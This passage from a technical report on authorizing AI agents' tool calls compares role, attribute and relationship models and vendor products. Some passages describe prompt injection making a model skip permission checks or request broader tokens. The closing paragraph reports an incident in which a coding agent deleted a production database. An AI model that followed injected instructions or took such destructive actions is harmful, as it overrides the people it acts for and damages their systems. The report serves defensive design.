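| `post_message`, `issue_refund` | The latest available | More load on the permission store |

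A stale tool list is usually harmless because the system checks permission again when the agent calls a tool. For posts and refunds, the load on the permission store matters more than the slower checks, particularly if many agents work in parallel.

AuthZed recommends storing a token beside each document and replacing it whenever someone changes the document's content or who can access it. So after Bob removes the assistant's access to a document, the next check has to take the removal into account even if the text hasn't changed.

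Folders and groups make this harder. If Bob removes the assistant from a folder, checks on the files inside have to use the folder's new token. If he removes Alice from the project team, neither the files nor the folder changes, so their tokens don't help. The application could require the latest data for all of Alice's checks until the old copies have expired.

AuthZed also suggests that a web application can give the token to the user's browser, which returns it with the next request. An agent's model is a poor place to keep the token, because the model might omit it or follow an injected instruction to send an older one. *Consistency model*, from the open-source authorization project Kessel, describes a mode in which the server looks up the token in its own database. This is slower than receiving the token from the caller, but Project Kessel recommends it for critical decisions.

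Short-lived tokens reduce exposure without changing the permission store. Replacing a one-hour token with a five-minute one cuts the maximum number of calls an agent can make after revocation from 18,000 to 1,500. The agent then has to renew its token 12 times an hour, and if the token server fails, every agent stops within five minutes. Renewal helps only if the server looks up the current permissions each time instead of copying the roles from the old token.

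People can also avoid the new enemy problem by waiting. If no copy lasts longer than 20 seconds, Carol can safely add the bonus list 20 seconds after Bob removes the assistant. This takes no extra work, but it works only if Carol knows when the removal took effect and how long the copies last.

Fresh permission checks don't correct outdated copies elsewhere, such as those in a search index. When authority has passed through several agents, revoking it also requires working out which of them should lose access.

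### The gap between the check and the action

A permission can change after it is checked, even if the check used the latest data. SpiceDB's `fully_consistent` level uses a snapshot from the start of the request, so it misses later writes. Zanzibar doesn't require an application to check permission and save content in the same transaction, so a user could lose access between the two steps. The gap between check and action is very short for most calls, but it can last hours if an agent schedules an action or waits for approval.

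Tallam compares three times at which a long task can check permissions. Checking only at the start is simple but allows access to data restricted after the task began. Checking at every access prevents this, but the task may fail halfway and leave work to undo. Checking before delivering the result keeps it from a user who has lost access, but the work may be wasted. For a payroll report that takes two hours, a company can combine the last two by checking every read and then checking Bob's access again before giving him the report.

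Queued actions need another permission check when they run. Suppose Bob approves an announcement at 14:00 for the assistant to post to the company channel at 17:00. At 15:00 he changes jobs and loses the `announcer` role. If the program that processes the queue checks only its own service account's permissions, it will still post the announcement.

Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of a grant authorized an operation and checking whether anyone has revoked that grant. The queue entry could contain:

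```
call:      post_message("company", <approved text>)
user:      bob
agent:     assistant
grant:     g-17, version 3
approval:  valid until 18:00
```

At 17:00, the program should use the latest data to confirm that the grant is still valid at version 3 and that Bob and the assistant may still post. It should also confirm that the approval hasn't expired and that the text is exactly what Bob approved. Bob no longer has the role, so the program should cancel the post and notify someone. These checks will sometimes stop legitimate work when nobody is available to renew an approval.

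Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of a revocation depends on how far the action has progressed:

| State of the action | What revocation can still do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the data | Prevent the read |
| The data are in the agent's context or memory | Nothing by itself; other controls must limit their use |
| The action is in the company's queue | Stop it, if the program checks again |
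| An outside service has accepted the request | Nothing, unless that service can cancel it |
| A recipient has received the data | Nothing |

The company therefore has the most control while an action is still in its own queue. It could hold refunds and messages to outsiders for 30 seconds and then check permissions again. The second check would catch revocations made during the wait. It would also catch earlier ones that the first check missed because it used a cached permission, as long as cached permissions expire in less than 30 seconds.

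## Using the models together

A decision about a tool call may need seven kinds of fact, and none of the three models handles all of them well. In this table, "natural" means the basic model already has a place for the fact, and "added" means the model needs an extension or another component.

| Fact | Roles | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is calling | Natural: an agent can hold a role | Natural: the agent's name is one more value to test | Natural: an agent can be a node |
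| For which user | Added: a session has one user, so the agent needs a second check | Natural: one rule can test both | Added: a check names one subject, so the other needs its own check or a contextual tuple |
| The user's relation to the resource | Added: each folder needs its own role or role parameter | Added: the application has to store and supply the links | Natural: the relation is a path |
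| Limits of the delegation | Added: choosing active roles limits scope, but not time | Added: a rule can test the limits once someone has recorded them | Added: a tuple records the grant, but an expiry time needs a condition |
| Argument values | Absent: an amount changes neither the operation nor the object | Natural: a rule can compare any value in the request | Added: a tuple needs a condition |
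| Time and call count | Absent: the model has no place for either | Natural: a rule can compare both, though another component keeps the count | Added: a condition needs the current value with each check |
| History and purpose | Added: another component has to switch roles on and off | Added: another component has to record or infer them | Added: the application has to write and delete tuples for each task |

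The attribute-based model expresses the most requirements naturally, but the application has to gather the attribute values for every decision. All three models need extra mechanisms to handle delegation limits, history and purpose, so a company can't avoid that work by choosing another model.

### Giving each model its own job

A practical approach is to use roles to determine which tools the agent sees, relationships to determine which resources it can reach, and attributes to restrict each call's arguments and the conditions under which it can run.

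Red Hat (2025) describes a gateway that handles the first of these jobs. It puts the user's permitted tools in a signed token, and a second component verifies the signature and removes all other tools from the list. For the third job, Cerbos' *Policy-driven MCP routing* gives the example of a role that can change payment records through a direct database connection but can only read them through an agent, so the agent can call `get_payment` but not `void_transaction`. This rule works only if the enforcement point knows that the request came through an agent.

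If every layer has to agree, the decision is

allow = roles allow ∧ relationships allow ∧ attributes allow.

An administrator can then tighten one layer without accidentally granting access through another. Each layer also limits what the agent can do, even if the other two contain mistakes.

### Conditions on edges or policies that read the graph

A company can combine relationships and attributes in two ways. It can attach attribute tests to tuples, as OpenFGA's conditions do, or give relationship data to a policy engine. The policy engine might receive part of the graph, such as Bob's teams and the account's region. It might instead receive only the result of a relationship check, as in this Cedar rule:

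```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Account
)
when {
  context.can_refund &&
  context.amount <= 250
};
```

Here the enforcement point first asks the relationship engine whether Bob can refund this account, then passes the answer on as `context.can_refund`.

The two designs differ when Bob has more than one route to the tool. With edge conditions, the route with the highest limit applies, while the Cedar rule limits every route to $250 unless another `permit` rule allows more. Anyone allowed to write the tuple can set the limit in its condition, while a change to the Cedar policy can go through code review.

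Edge conditions therefore suit limits that vary between grants, such as a Friday expiry on a folder Bob shares, while a policy suits limits that apply to everyone, such as office hours. OpenFGA's *Policy Engines vs. Relationship Engines* describes a similar pairing, with a relationship engine inside the application and a policy engine for infrastructure. But a separate policy makes lists less accurate, because a reverse query to the relationship engine does not apply the policy's limits.

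### One refund through three layers

Suppose Bob has a new role, `refund-clerk`, and the assistant's role also includes refunds. The company stores regions in the relationship graph and keeps the $250 limit and office hours in a policy.

1. Bob starts the assistant with `refund-clerk` active. Both his role and the assistant's include `issue_refund`, so the tool appears on the list.
2. At 10:30, the model requests a $180 refund on account 4471. The enforcement point checks both roles again, because a model can request a tool that isn't on its list.
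3. The relationship engine checks (`user:bob`, `can_refund`, `account:4471`) against the latest data. Bob is on the EU region's staff and the account is in that region, so the check returns true.
4. The policy engine confirms that the assistant is calling, the amount is at most $250 and it is office hours.
5. The enforcement point reserves $180 from the day's refund allowance and sends the payment service exactly the values it checked.

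Small changes to the request cause different layers to refuse it:

| Request at 10:30 | Roles | Relationships | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, $180, EU account | allow | allow | allow |
| Bob, $1,800, EU account | allow | allow | deny |
| Bob, $180, American account | allow | deny | not evaluated |
| Alice, who isn't a refund clerk, $180, EU account | deny | not evaluated | not evaluated |

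The layers in this table test different things, so they don't contradict each other. Two layers do conflict when they store the same fact and one copy is out of date. Suppose Bob moves to marketing and an administrator removes him from the EU region's staff, but his token lists `refund-clerk` for another 40 minutes. The role check passes and the relationship check fails, so the system correctly denies the refund. The reverse can happen to a new clerk whose tuple exists but whose token is too old to include the role, and who therefore has to sign in again.

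Requiring both layers protects against an outdated permission only if both record the relevant fact. The $250 limit exists only in the policy, so a server with an old copy that sets the limit at $500 could approve a $400 refund.

The enforcement point should refuse the refund if any layer is unavailable, so using more layers makes outages more common. If each of three layers works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time. The enforcement point would then refuse refunds for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for one layer. During an outage, the company could still show the tool list from a recent copy.

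If the relationship engine is unavailable, skipping its check would be dangerous. With only the role check left, Bob's assistant could refund American accounts, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by overloading the engine.

### The CNOE agent platform

CNOE, an open-source platform engineering project, has published a layered design for its agent platform, CAIPE. In CNOE's *Comprehensive RBAC Refactor*, an identity server called Keycloak signs users in and issues tokens with broad roles such as `admin` and `chat_user`. AgentGateway, an open-source proxy unrelated to AWS's AgentCore Gateway, verifies the token and sends a check to OpenFGA before passing a request to an MCP server. OpenFGA stores the relationships between people, teams, agents and tools. For example, giving the platform engineering team access to Jira creates this relationship:

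`team:platform-engineering#member can_call tool:jira_*`

However, the gateway didn't use that relationship by default. It checked only whether the user had permission on a single object, `mcp_gateway:list`, which represented the whole gateway. A user who passed that check could get through the gateway whether the request was for Jira or GitHub. CNOE stored the detailed relationships for use once the gateway could include the tool in its checks. Until then, an administrator looking at the graph could see tool restrictions that the gateway wasn't enforcing.

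CNOE's *RBAC Architecture*, which includes changes up to June 2026, describes a partial fix. The software that runs the agents can now attach a signed header that identifies the agent. For each tool call with this header, the gateway's authorization component makes two more checks:

```
user:<id>      can_use   agent:<agent>
agent:<agent>  can_call  tool:<server>/<tool>
```

If nobody configures the signing secret, the gateway still makes only the broad check. The new checks don't connect the user directly to the tool, so the gateway lets anyone who can use an agent use all of that agent's tools. They also don't identify the Jira ticket or code repository that a call would change.

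The service behind the gateway has to make that last decision, which depends on the credential it receives. A user who has connected a personal GitHub account acts with their own token. For everyone else, the platform uses the organization's token. GitHub then checks what that token can do, which brings back the confused deputy problem for users with less access.

CNOE also reduced the overlap between its layers. Tokens used to contain an `active_team` value, but according to CNOE's *Roles vs Scopes*, the component that added it didn't check membership, so someone who could request a token for the finance team could get one without having joined the team. The stored relationship was the proof of membership. CNOE has since removed that value and stopped creating Keycloak roles for its own permissions. Its architecture document still describes a fallback to roles in the web interface when the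 decision service is unavailable, but it also says that new code must not check the old roles.

The gateway refuses requests when OpenFGA doesn't answer within a time limit, originally 200 milliseconds. When an agent listed its tools, it caused a burst of simultaneous checks. Some timed out, and users saw working servers reported as unavailable. CNOE raised the limit to 10 seconds, so users may now wait longer for a refusal when OpenFGA doesn't answer.

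### The dispute over policy engines

AuthZed, which develops SpiceDB, argues that policy engines such as Cedar are a poor fit for agents. In *Policy Engines for AI Agents*, AuthZed's chief executive, Moshenko (2026), compares a photo-sharing example from Cedar's website with his own SpiceDB version.

| | Cedar | SpiceDB |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | 131 lines | about 20 lines, including 3 of comments |
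| Data | 57 lines | 4 relationships |
| Policy | 12 lines | part of the schema |

Comparing 200 lines with 20 therefore counts Cedar's data but leaves out SpiceDB's. The two versions also grant different permissions. One of the Cedar rules lets Alice view a vacation photo. No user could view a photo under the schema that AuthZed published, because only accounts and albums can have the `view` permission and the schema has no way to connect a user to either. Nobody has the `create` or `list` permissions either, because both are set to `nil`.

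The Cedar example is also unusually long. Moshenko points out that it defines groups its rules never use, but this is a fault in the example rather than the language. Cutler and colleagues' Cedar schema for a to-do application takes five lines, with some actions and attributes omitted.

A fairer test is to write the same rules in both languages. Suppose people can view photos in accounts they own and photos that someone has shared with them. In SpiceDB:

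```
definition user {}
definition account {
  relation owner: user
}
definition photo {
  relation account: account
  relation viewer: user
  permission view = viewer + account->owner
}
```

In Cedar:

```
entity User;
entity Account { owner: User };
entity Photo { account: Account, viewers: Set<User> };
action view appliesTo { principal: [User], resource: [Photo] };
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
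when {
  principal == resource.account.owner ||
  resource.viewers.contains(principal)
};
```

Both versions take nine lines. This version needs only a new entry in the photo's `viewers` each time Alice gets access to a photo, whereas AuthZed says the Cedar example would need another block of policy.

AuthZed has a much stronger argument about data, because Cedar's speed figures don't include the time needed to collect it. Any service can use SpiceDB to check whether Alice may view a photo without first finding out which groups she belongs to. SpiceDB can also cache results that many services need.

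Moshenko accepts that policy engines suit decisions that need only the data in the request, such as whether an internet address is on an approved list. By that standard, they also suit refund limits, because the request contains the amount.

A $250 limit is a fixed policy that works whatever plan the agent chooses, although AuthZed also argues that nobody can write a fixed policy for an agent whose actions are unpredictable. Developers write a SpiceDB schema in advance too, and the data can change between calls in both systems.

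The main arguments for policy engines are analysis, deny rules and speed. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that Cedar's design denies any request that matches a `forbid` rule and allows nothing without a matching `permit`. They also proved by hand that Cedar's method for comparing two policies neither misses differences nor reports false ones. AWS cites readability and automated analysis as reasons to use Cedar for agents' tool calls.

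Deny rules are useful for restrictions that apply to many tools. Suppose the company puts every action that changes data into a group called `change_data`. One rule can then stop the experimental agent from using any of them:

```
forbid (principal, action in Action::"change_data", resource)
when { context.agent == "experimental" };
```

OpenFGA's `but not` applies to a single relation, so a developer would have to add the exclusion to each relation that permits a change.

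Cedar's speed advantage matters most when the facts needed for a decision are already available. Cedar can also index rules by user and resource and evaluate only the relevant ones. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, this made decisions 10 to 18 times faster when each grant was a separate rule made from a template.

CNOE's *Policy Engine Comparison for Agentic AI, OBO & Impersonation Workflows* (2026) rates both Cedar and OpenFGA as excellent for limiting agents' tool calls. The drawbacks it lists are that OpenFGA needs someone to manage the tuples and keep them in sync with Keycloak, and that Cedar lacks standard interfaces for managing policies and data. A relationship engine such as OpenFGA is the better choice when access depends on sharing and nested folders, while a policy engine such as Cedar is better for limits on arguments and for bans that cover many tools.

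### What mixing costs

Each additional store can hold an outdated copy of a permission. CNOE's platform keeps agents' settings in a database and the matching relationship tuples in OpenFGA. When someone changed an agent's visibility from the whole organization to one team, the database changed, but the tuple that let everyone use the agent remained, so people outside the team could still find and chat with the agent. A similar fault left access in place after someone stopped sharing a skill, a reusable set of instructions for agents.

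CNOE fixed both faults. Its *RBAC Workflows* also describes a tool that compares each team membership in the database with OpenFGA and reports whether they match. Removing copies, where possible, is better than checking them. CNOE used to copy every team's permissions from a knowledge base to the data source behind it. It now stores one relationship between the two, and the data source inherits the permissions.

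Auditing becomes harder because the explanation for one refund is spread across several systems. An auditor needs Bob's active roles, the tuples at that moment, the version of the policy and the values it tested. Cedar reports which rules determined its decision, but an OpenFGA check returns only true or false. The enforcement point should therefore save all the results under one request number. Listing everyone who could refund account 4471 is also hard. The graph can list the region's staff and the company can remove those without the right role, but the policy decision depends on the refund amount, which isn't known until someone makes a request.

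Rules can also have a combined effect that nobody has reviewed. Cedar's analysis covers Cedar rules, but it treats `context.can_refund` as a value that could be true for anyone, so it can't detect that an administrator has just added the whole company to the EU region's staff.

On CNOE's platform, for example, adding an agent to a team's Slack channel lets every member of that team use it there, even those without individual access. If an administrator later gives the agent a new tool, the whole team may be able to use that tool, even though the administrator changed only the agent. CNOE chose this sharing rule deliberately and explains it on the screen where administrators assign agents to channels.

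Tests of complete requests can catch some of these effects. A company could keep a list of calls with the expected decisions, such as refusing Alice's assistant when it tries to read payroll, and run them whenever someone changes a role, schema or policy. CNOE's automated tests reject a new resource type if nobody has recorded how the platform controls access to it. They also confirm that someone with no relationships gets no access. CNOE's tests would catch a missing check, but not individually correct permissions that combine to give unexpected access.

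## Who runs these systems, and what they have added for agents

The largest published deployments of relationship engines control which people can see which documents. Features that check an agent's tool calls are newer, and several of the main ones reached general availability only in 2026. General availability means the vendor supports a feature for production use, but it doesn't show how many customers have turned it on.

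### Relationship engines in production

Google runs Zanzibar for its own services. Airbnb built a similar internal system, Himeji, which its engineers described in 2021. Companies that don't want to build their own can use OpenFGA or SpiceDB.

Okta employees developed OpenFGA, which is the basis of the commercial service Auth0 FGA. According to OpenFGA, the project became open source in June 2022 and later joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure software. In October 2025, OpenFGA reached "incubating", the middle of the foundation's three levels. CNCF (2025) reports that hundreds of companies have deployed OpenFGA and that 37 publicly acknowledge using it in production.

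Read AI, which makes an AI assistant that takes notes in meetings, runs the largest OpenFGA deployment with published figures. According to OpenFGA's *Read AI Case Study*, which takes its figures from a public interview with a Read AI engineering manager, the company's store holds 5.3 billion relationship tuples and handles up to 5,200 requests a second. The average response takes 1.8 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile is 20 milliseconds. Zanzibar held nearly 400 times as many relationships when Google described it in 2019. Most other published loads are much smaller. According to OpenFGA's list of adopters, Docker handles 100 to 150 requests a second and Agicap, a finance software company, handles about 250. The list also includes Vitrolife, a healthcare company that synchronizes OpenFGA with Microsoft's identity service every hour, so a permission removed in one system could remain in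 the other for up to an hour.

Headspace, a mental health company, uses OpenFGA to decide who may talk to its AI companion, Ebb. OpenFGA's *Headspace Case Study* describes four batch checks that run in parallel for every message:

access = assigned to Ebb ∧ country allowed ∧ language allowed ∧ ¬ blocked by employer.

With basic roles, Headspace would have needed a role for each combination. The relationship graph avoids this by treating countries and languages as nodes. Originally, Ebb was the object and all its users were below it, so a check had to search the whole user population. Headspace reversed the direction, making each user the object, and the time for a check fell from 10–15 seconds to 10–15 milliseconds.

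These checks control access to an AI product, not what the AI may do once a conversation starts, so they are weak evidence of how well OpenFGA handles tool calls. OpenFGA documents schemas for agents, tasks and MCP servers, but it has published no production figures specifically for those schemas.

### SpiceDB at OpenAI

AuthZed's best-known customer is OpenAI, which lets business users connect ChatGPT to Google Drive, OneDrive, Box and other services. AuthZed, which sells the service, reports in a case study that the system has processed more than 37 billion documents and serves 5 million business users. An unnamed member of OpenAI's technical staff says in the case study that OpenAI takes in billions of customer documents, each of which needs its own permissions.

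OpenAI copies the permission rules of each connected service into a SpiceDB schema and the permissions themselves into SpiceDB's store. This lets one engine filter results from services with different sharing rules. But if Alice loses access to a file in Google Drive, ChatGPT could still show it to her until the change reaches the copy. AuthZed describes the copy as accurate but doesn't report how long changes take to reach it.

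According to AuthZed's *An Authorization Platform Built for the AI Era* (2026), Workday also runs AI applications in production on AuthZed's platform. AuthZed's integrations for LangChain and LangGraph filter documents before they reach the model and give agents a tool for checking permissions. AuthZed presents this as authorization at every tool call, but the permission check runs only if the model calls that tool. An injected instruction could make the model skip the check and call `issue_refund` directly. A LangGraph guide from AuthZed describes a safer design, in which the check is a fixed step in the program that the agent can't skip.

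AuthZed has also released SpiceBox, an open-source program that uses SpiceDB to restrict coding agents. The MCP servers in AuthZed's *October 2025 release* (2025) help developers write and test schemas with an AI assistant, but don't authorize an agent's other calls.

### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Verified Permissions, a general authorization service, and in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS announced the AgentCore version, called Policy, as a preview in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). It became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

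The company attaches a set of Cedar policies to an AgentCore gateway, which checks each tool call against them. A single policy can check both the user's role and a limit on the amount. An example in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* permits the tool `process_refund` if the user has the role `refund-agent` and the amount is less than 200.

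An administrator can also describe a policy in English. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains what happens next:

1. The service generates one or more candidate Cedar policies.
2. It validates them against the tools' argument formats.
3. It uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

This should catch a rule that accidentally lets everyone issue refunds. It can't check whether the administrator meant "under $200" or "up to $200", so a person still has to read the generated code.

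In June 2026, AWS added content screening to the same feature. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes guardrails that check each tool's inputs and each authorized action's outputs for signs of prompt injection or sensitive data. They can catch problems that the Cedar rules can't, such as a malicious instruction inside a document that Alice is allowed to read. But guardrails can miss an attack they don't recognize, whereas a Cedar limit of $200 applies to every refund that passes through the gateway.

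Open Policy Agent, the other widely used policy engine, reached CNCF's highest level, "graduated", in 2021. An Atlassian engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation announces graduation of Open Policy Agent* said the company chose it partly because it could build the engine into its other software. That adoption predates today's agents, but it shows that large companies trust the engine for ordinary services, and an MCP gateway can query it as those services do.

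### Microsoft's agent identities

The big identity platforms organize much of their administration around roles, and their main addition for agents is a separate kind of identity. Microsoft first previewed its version, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025 and now lists it as generally available. Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, dates the release to April 2026, while HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026) dates it to May 1.

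Previously, developers registered agents as ordinary applications. Agent ID replaces this with a three-level hierarchy. A blueprint is a template that sets the credentials and policies for one kind of agent, and each agent made from it has its own identity. A company can therefore block one faulty agent without blocking the rest. Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint, which saves work, but one mistake in a blueprint could then give all its agents too much access.

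Entra issues the agent a token that describes its permissions, but the service that receives the token still has to decide whether to allow each call, such as a request from Alice's assistant to read the salary file for her.

Microsoft also uses roles to control who manages agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), an administrator of the agent registry can give a principal a role over a chosen set of agents, but can't assign that role to a group. Such a role might let Bob edit an agent's record, but it doesn't determine which tools the agent can call.

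### Okta and Auth0

Okta sells two sets of agent products, one under its own name for companies that manage many agents and one under the Auth0 name for software developers. Okta's *Product Innovation* lists their release stages:

| Feature | Purpose | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0 for AI Agents | Identity tools for developers of customer-facing agents | Generally available, November 2025 |
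| Okta for AI Agents | A directory of agents, with controls on their access | Generally available, April 2026 |
| Agent-to-Agent Connections | Limits on which agents may call which others | Generally available, July 2026 |
| Agent Gateway | Checks on agents' connections to tools | Generally available, October 2026 |
| Agent as Principal | A separate identity and permissions for each agent | Early access, July 2026 |
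| Token Vault downscoping | Tokens with fewer permissions than the user granted | Early access, August 2026 |
| FGA Permissions Index | A copy of users' permissions for fast searches | Beta, May 2026 |

The Agent Gateway is the closest of these to a complete enforcement point. Okta (2026) describes how it handles a tool call:

1. It verifies the identities of the agent and of the user behind it.
2. It checks the policies that apply to that agent.
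3. It obtains a short-lived credential for the tool and keeps it out of the agent's reach.
4. It logs the agent, the user and the outcome.

The third step protects against credential theft because the agent never receives the credential and so can't leak it. The procedure covers which agent is connecting to which tool and for whom. Okta doesn't describe a check on argument values, such as a refund amount, so a company that needs one should plan to add it to the tool or a policy engine.

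Internal MCP servers often reach other systems through one shared service account, which makes them confused deputies. In November 2026, Okta released a related feature that lets such a server exchange its token for a new one at each further step. Each new token identifies the person who started the task.

Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, says the company was mostly not in the path of requests before the gateway. In an interview reported in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026), he described plans to add intent-based authorization in 2027, which would use the agent's context and permitted tools to inform decisions. Researchers still don't know how narrowly to set those permissions without blocking legitimate work, a problem Noyan's classifier also had.

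Auth0's Token Vault keeps the user's long-lived credentials away from the agent. The user consents once, and Auth0 stores the resulting refresh token. For each operation, the agent requests an access token that lasts minutes. Downscoping lets the application or the agent request fewer permissions than the user granted. This is useful if the application's own code chooses the permissions, because an injected instruction could make the model request everything the user granted.

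*Auth0 gives developers the identity layer to securely ship agentic apps* (Davies, 2026) announced two other features as generally available in May 2026: authorization for MCP clients, and a token exchange that keeps actions by later services tied to the right user.

Auth0 sells a relationship-based engine but advises that attribute-based rules alone are enough for most teams. It says relationships become worthwhile when a company has thousands of links between users and resources across many customers. This advice is more credible than most vendors' recommendations because it goes against Auth0's commercial interest.

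### One interface for different engines

A company that uses several of these products could need a different query format for each. The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API, usually called AuthZEN after the working group that wrote it, is meant to prevent this. The foundation's members approved the final version in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

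Besides single queries, the standard has a batch format. The enforcement point could use it to check both Alice's access to the design document and her task's access:

```
{
  "resource": { "type": "document", "id": "design" },
  "options": { "evaluations_semantic": "deny_on_first_deny" },
  "evaluations": [
    { "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
      "action":  { "name": "viewer" } },
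    { "subject": { "type": "task", "id": "81" },
      "action":  { "name": "read" } }
  ]
}
```

The resource at the top applies to both checks. With `deny_on_first_deny`, the decision point stops as soon as one check fails, so the option works like "and". `permit_on_first_permit` works like "or". If a developer chose it by mistake, the decision point would stop after confirming Alice's own access and never check the limits of her task. The default runs every check and returns all the results.

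The decision point's response can contain more than true or false. Gazitt and colleagues give examples in which it includes separate reasons for administrators and users, or a request that the user sign in again with a stronger method. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, stresses that a refusal must never look like a technical error, and that a malformed request must never be reported as a refusal. This matters for agents, which might reasonably retry after an error but shouldn't keep retrying a call that policy forbids.

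The standard also defines searches for the resources, subjects or actions that a policy would allow. OpenFGA lists the actions a user may take on a document by evaluating every relation that its schema defines for documents, but it doesn't yet divide long search results into pages. The identity company cidaas built its decision point on Open Policy Agent. Its *AuthZEN Search* explains that the decision point evaluates the policy as far as it can with the facts it has, then turns the remaining conditions into a database filter, such as region = "EU" for Bob's refunds. The service sends that filter to the company's own data and can then run the full policy on each result.

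A common format doesn't make the engines interchangeable. Gazitt and colleagues note that many engines store no data. If the company replaced OpenFGA with one of these, the query about Alice would still be valid, but the enforcement point would have to look up her teams and the document's folder first. The administrators would also have to rewrite the rules in the new engine's language.

The extensions that matter most for agents aren't final. OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* lists four working group drafts:

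- **COAZ Framework:** a general way to turn any system's requests into AuthZEN queries.
- **COAZ-MCP Binding:** the version for MCP messages.
- **Access Request and Approval Profile:** a way to ask for access after a refusal. The refusal stands until someone approves the request and the decision point evaluates the call again.
- **Profile for Obligations:** actions that the enforcement point must perform if it acts on a decision, which might include notifying the security team about a large refund.

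Tulshibagwale and Olivier explain that the MCP binding has a default mapping for each type of message, so a gateway can query a decision point even for a tool nobody has configured. But without a mapping specific to `read_document`, the decision point may only be able to determine whether Alice can use the tool.

There is still little evidence of adoption. Logius, the Dutch government's digital infrastructure agency, has published the *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, a national version of the main standard. The working group also runs a program to certify that products conform. But even Cerbos, whose co-founder helped write the MCP binding, has not verified the two integrations it describes in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*.

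### How companies authorize agents in practice

Microsoft reports that when it released its first preview of Agent ID, it learned that few organizations knew how many agents were running in their environment. A gateway can't check calls from an agent that isn't connected to it, so Okta and Microsoft both sell tools for finding agents.

Survey figures on agent security come mostly from companies that sell it. Okta cites a survey in which 88% of organizations had experienced agent-related security incidents, but only 22% treated agents as identities in their own right. The 88% figure depends heavily on what respondents counted as an incident, which could range from a blocked request to a data leak. In July 2026, Okta also cited a finding that 84% of organizations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behavior or access. That fits poorly with the survey Alger reported, in which nearly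 all respondents were confident about their agents' access. The questions were different, but a company that knew its agents' permissions should have less reason to fear an audit.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendor marketing, and found few documented deployments in which every consequential agent action is reliably traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions rather than only reading data. The study counted published tools, so it doesn't show how many companies use them.

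The PocketOS incident, in which a coding agent deleted a production database, shows a limit of gateways. A gateway that checked only the agent's assigned tools wouldn't have checked the request if the agent sent it straight to the service with a token it had found. To stop the deletion, PocketOS needed a token that couldn't delete production data, or a service that required separate approval to delete it.
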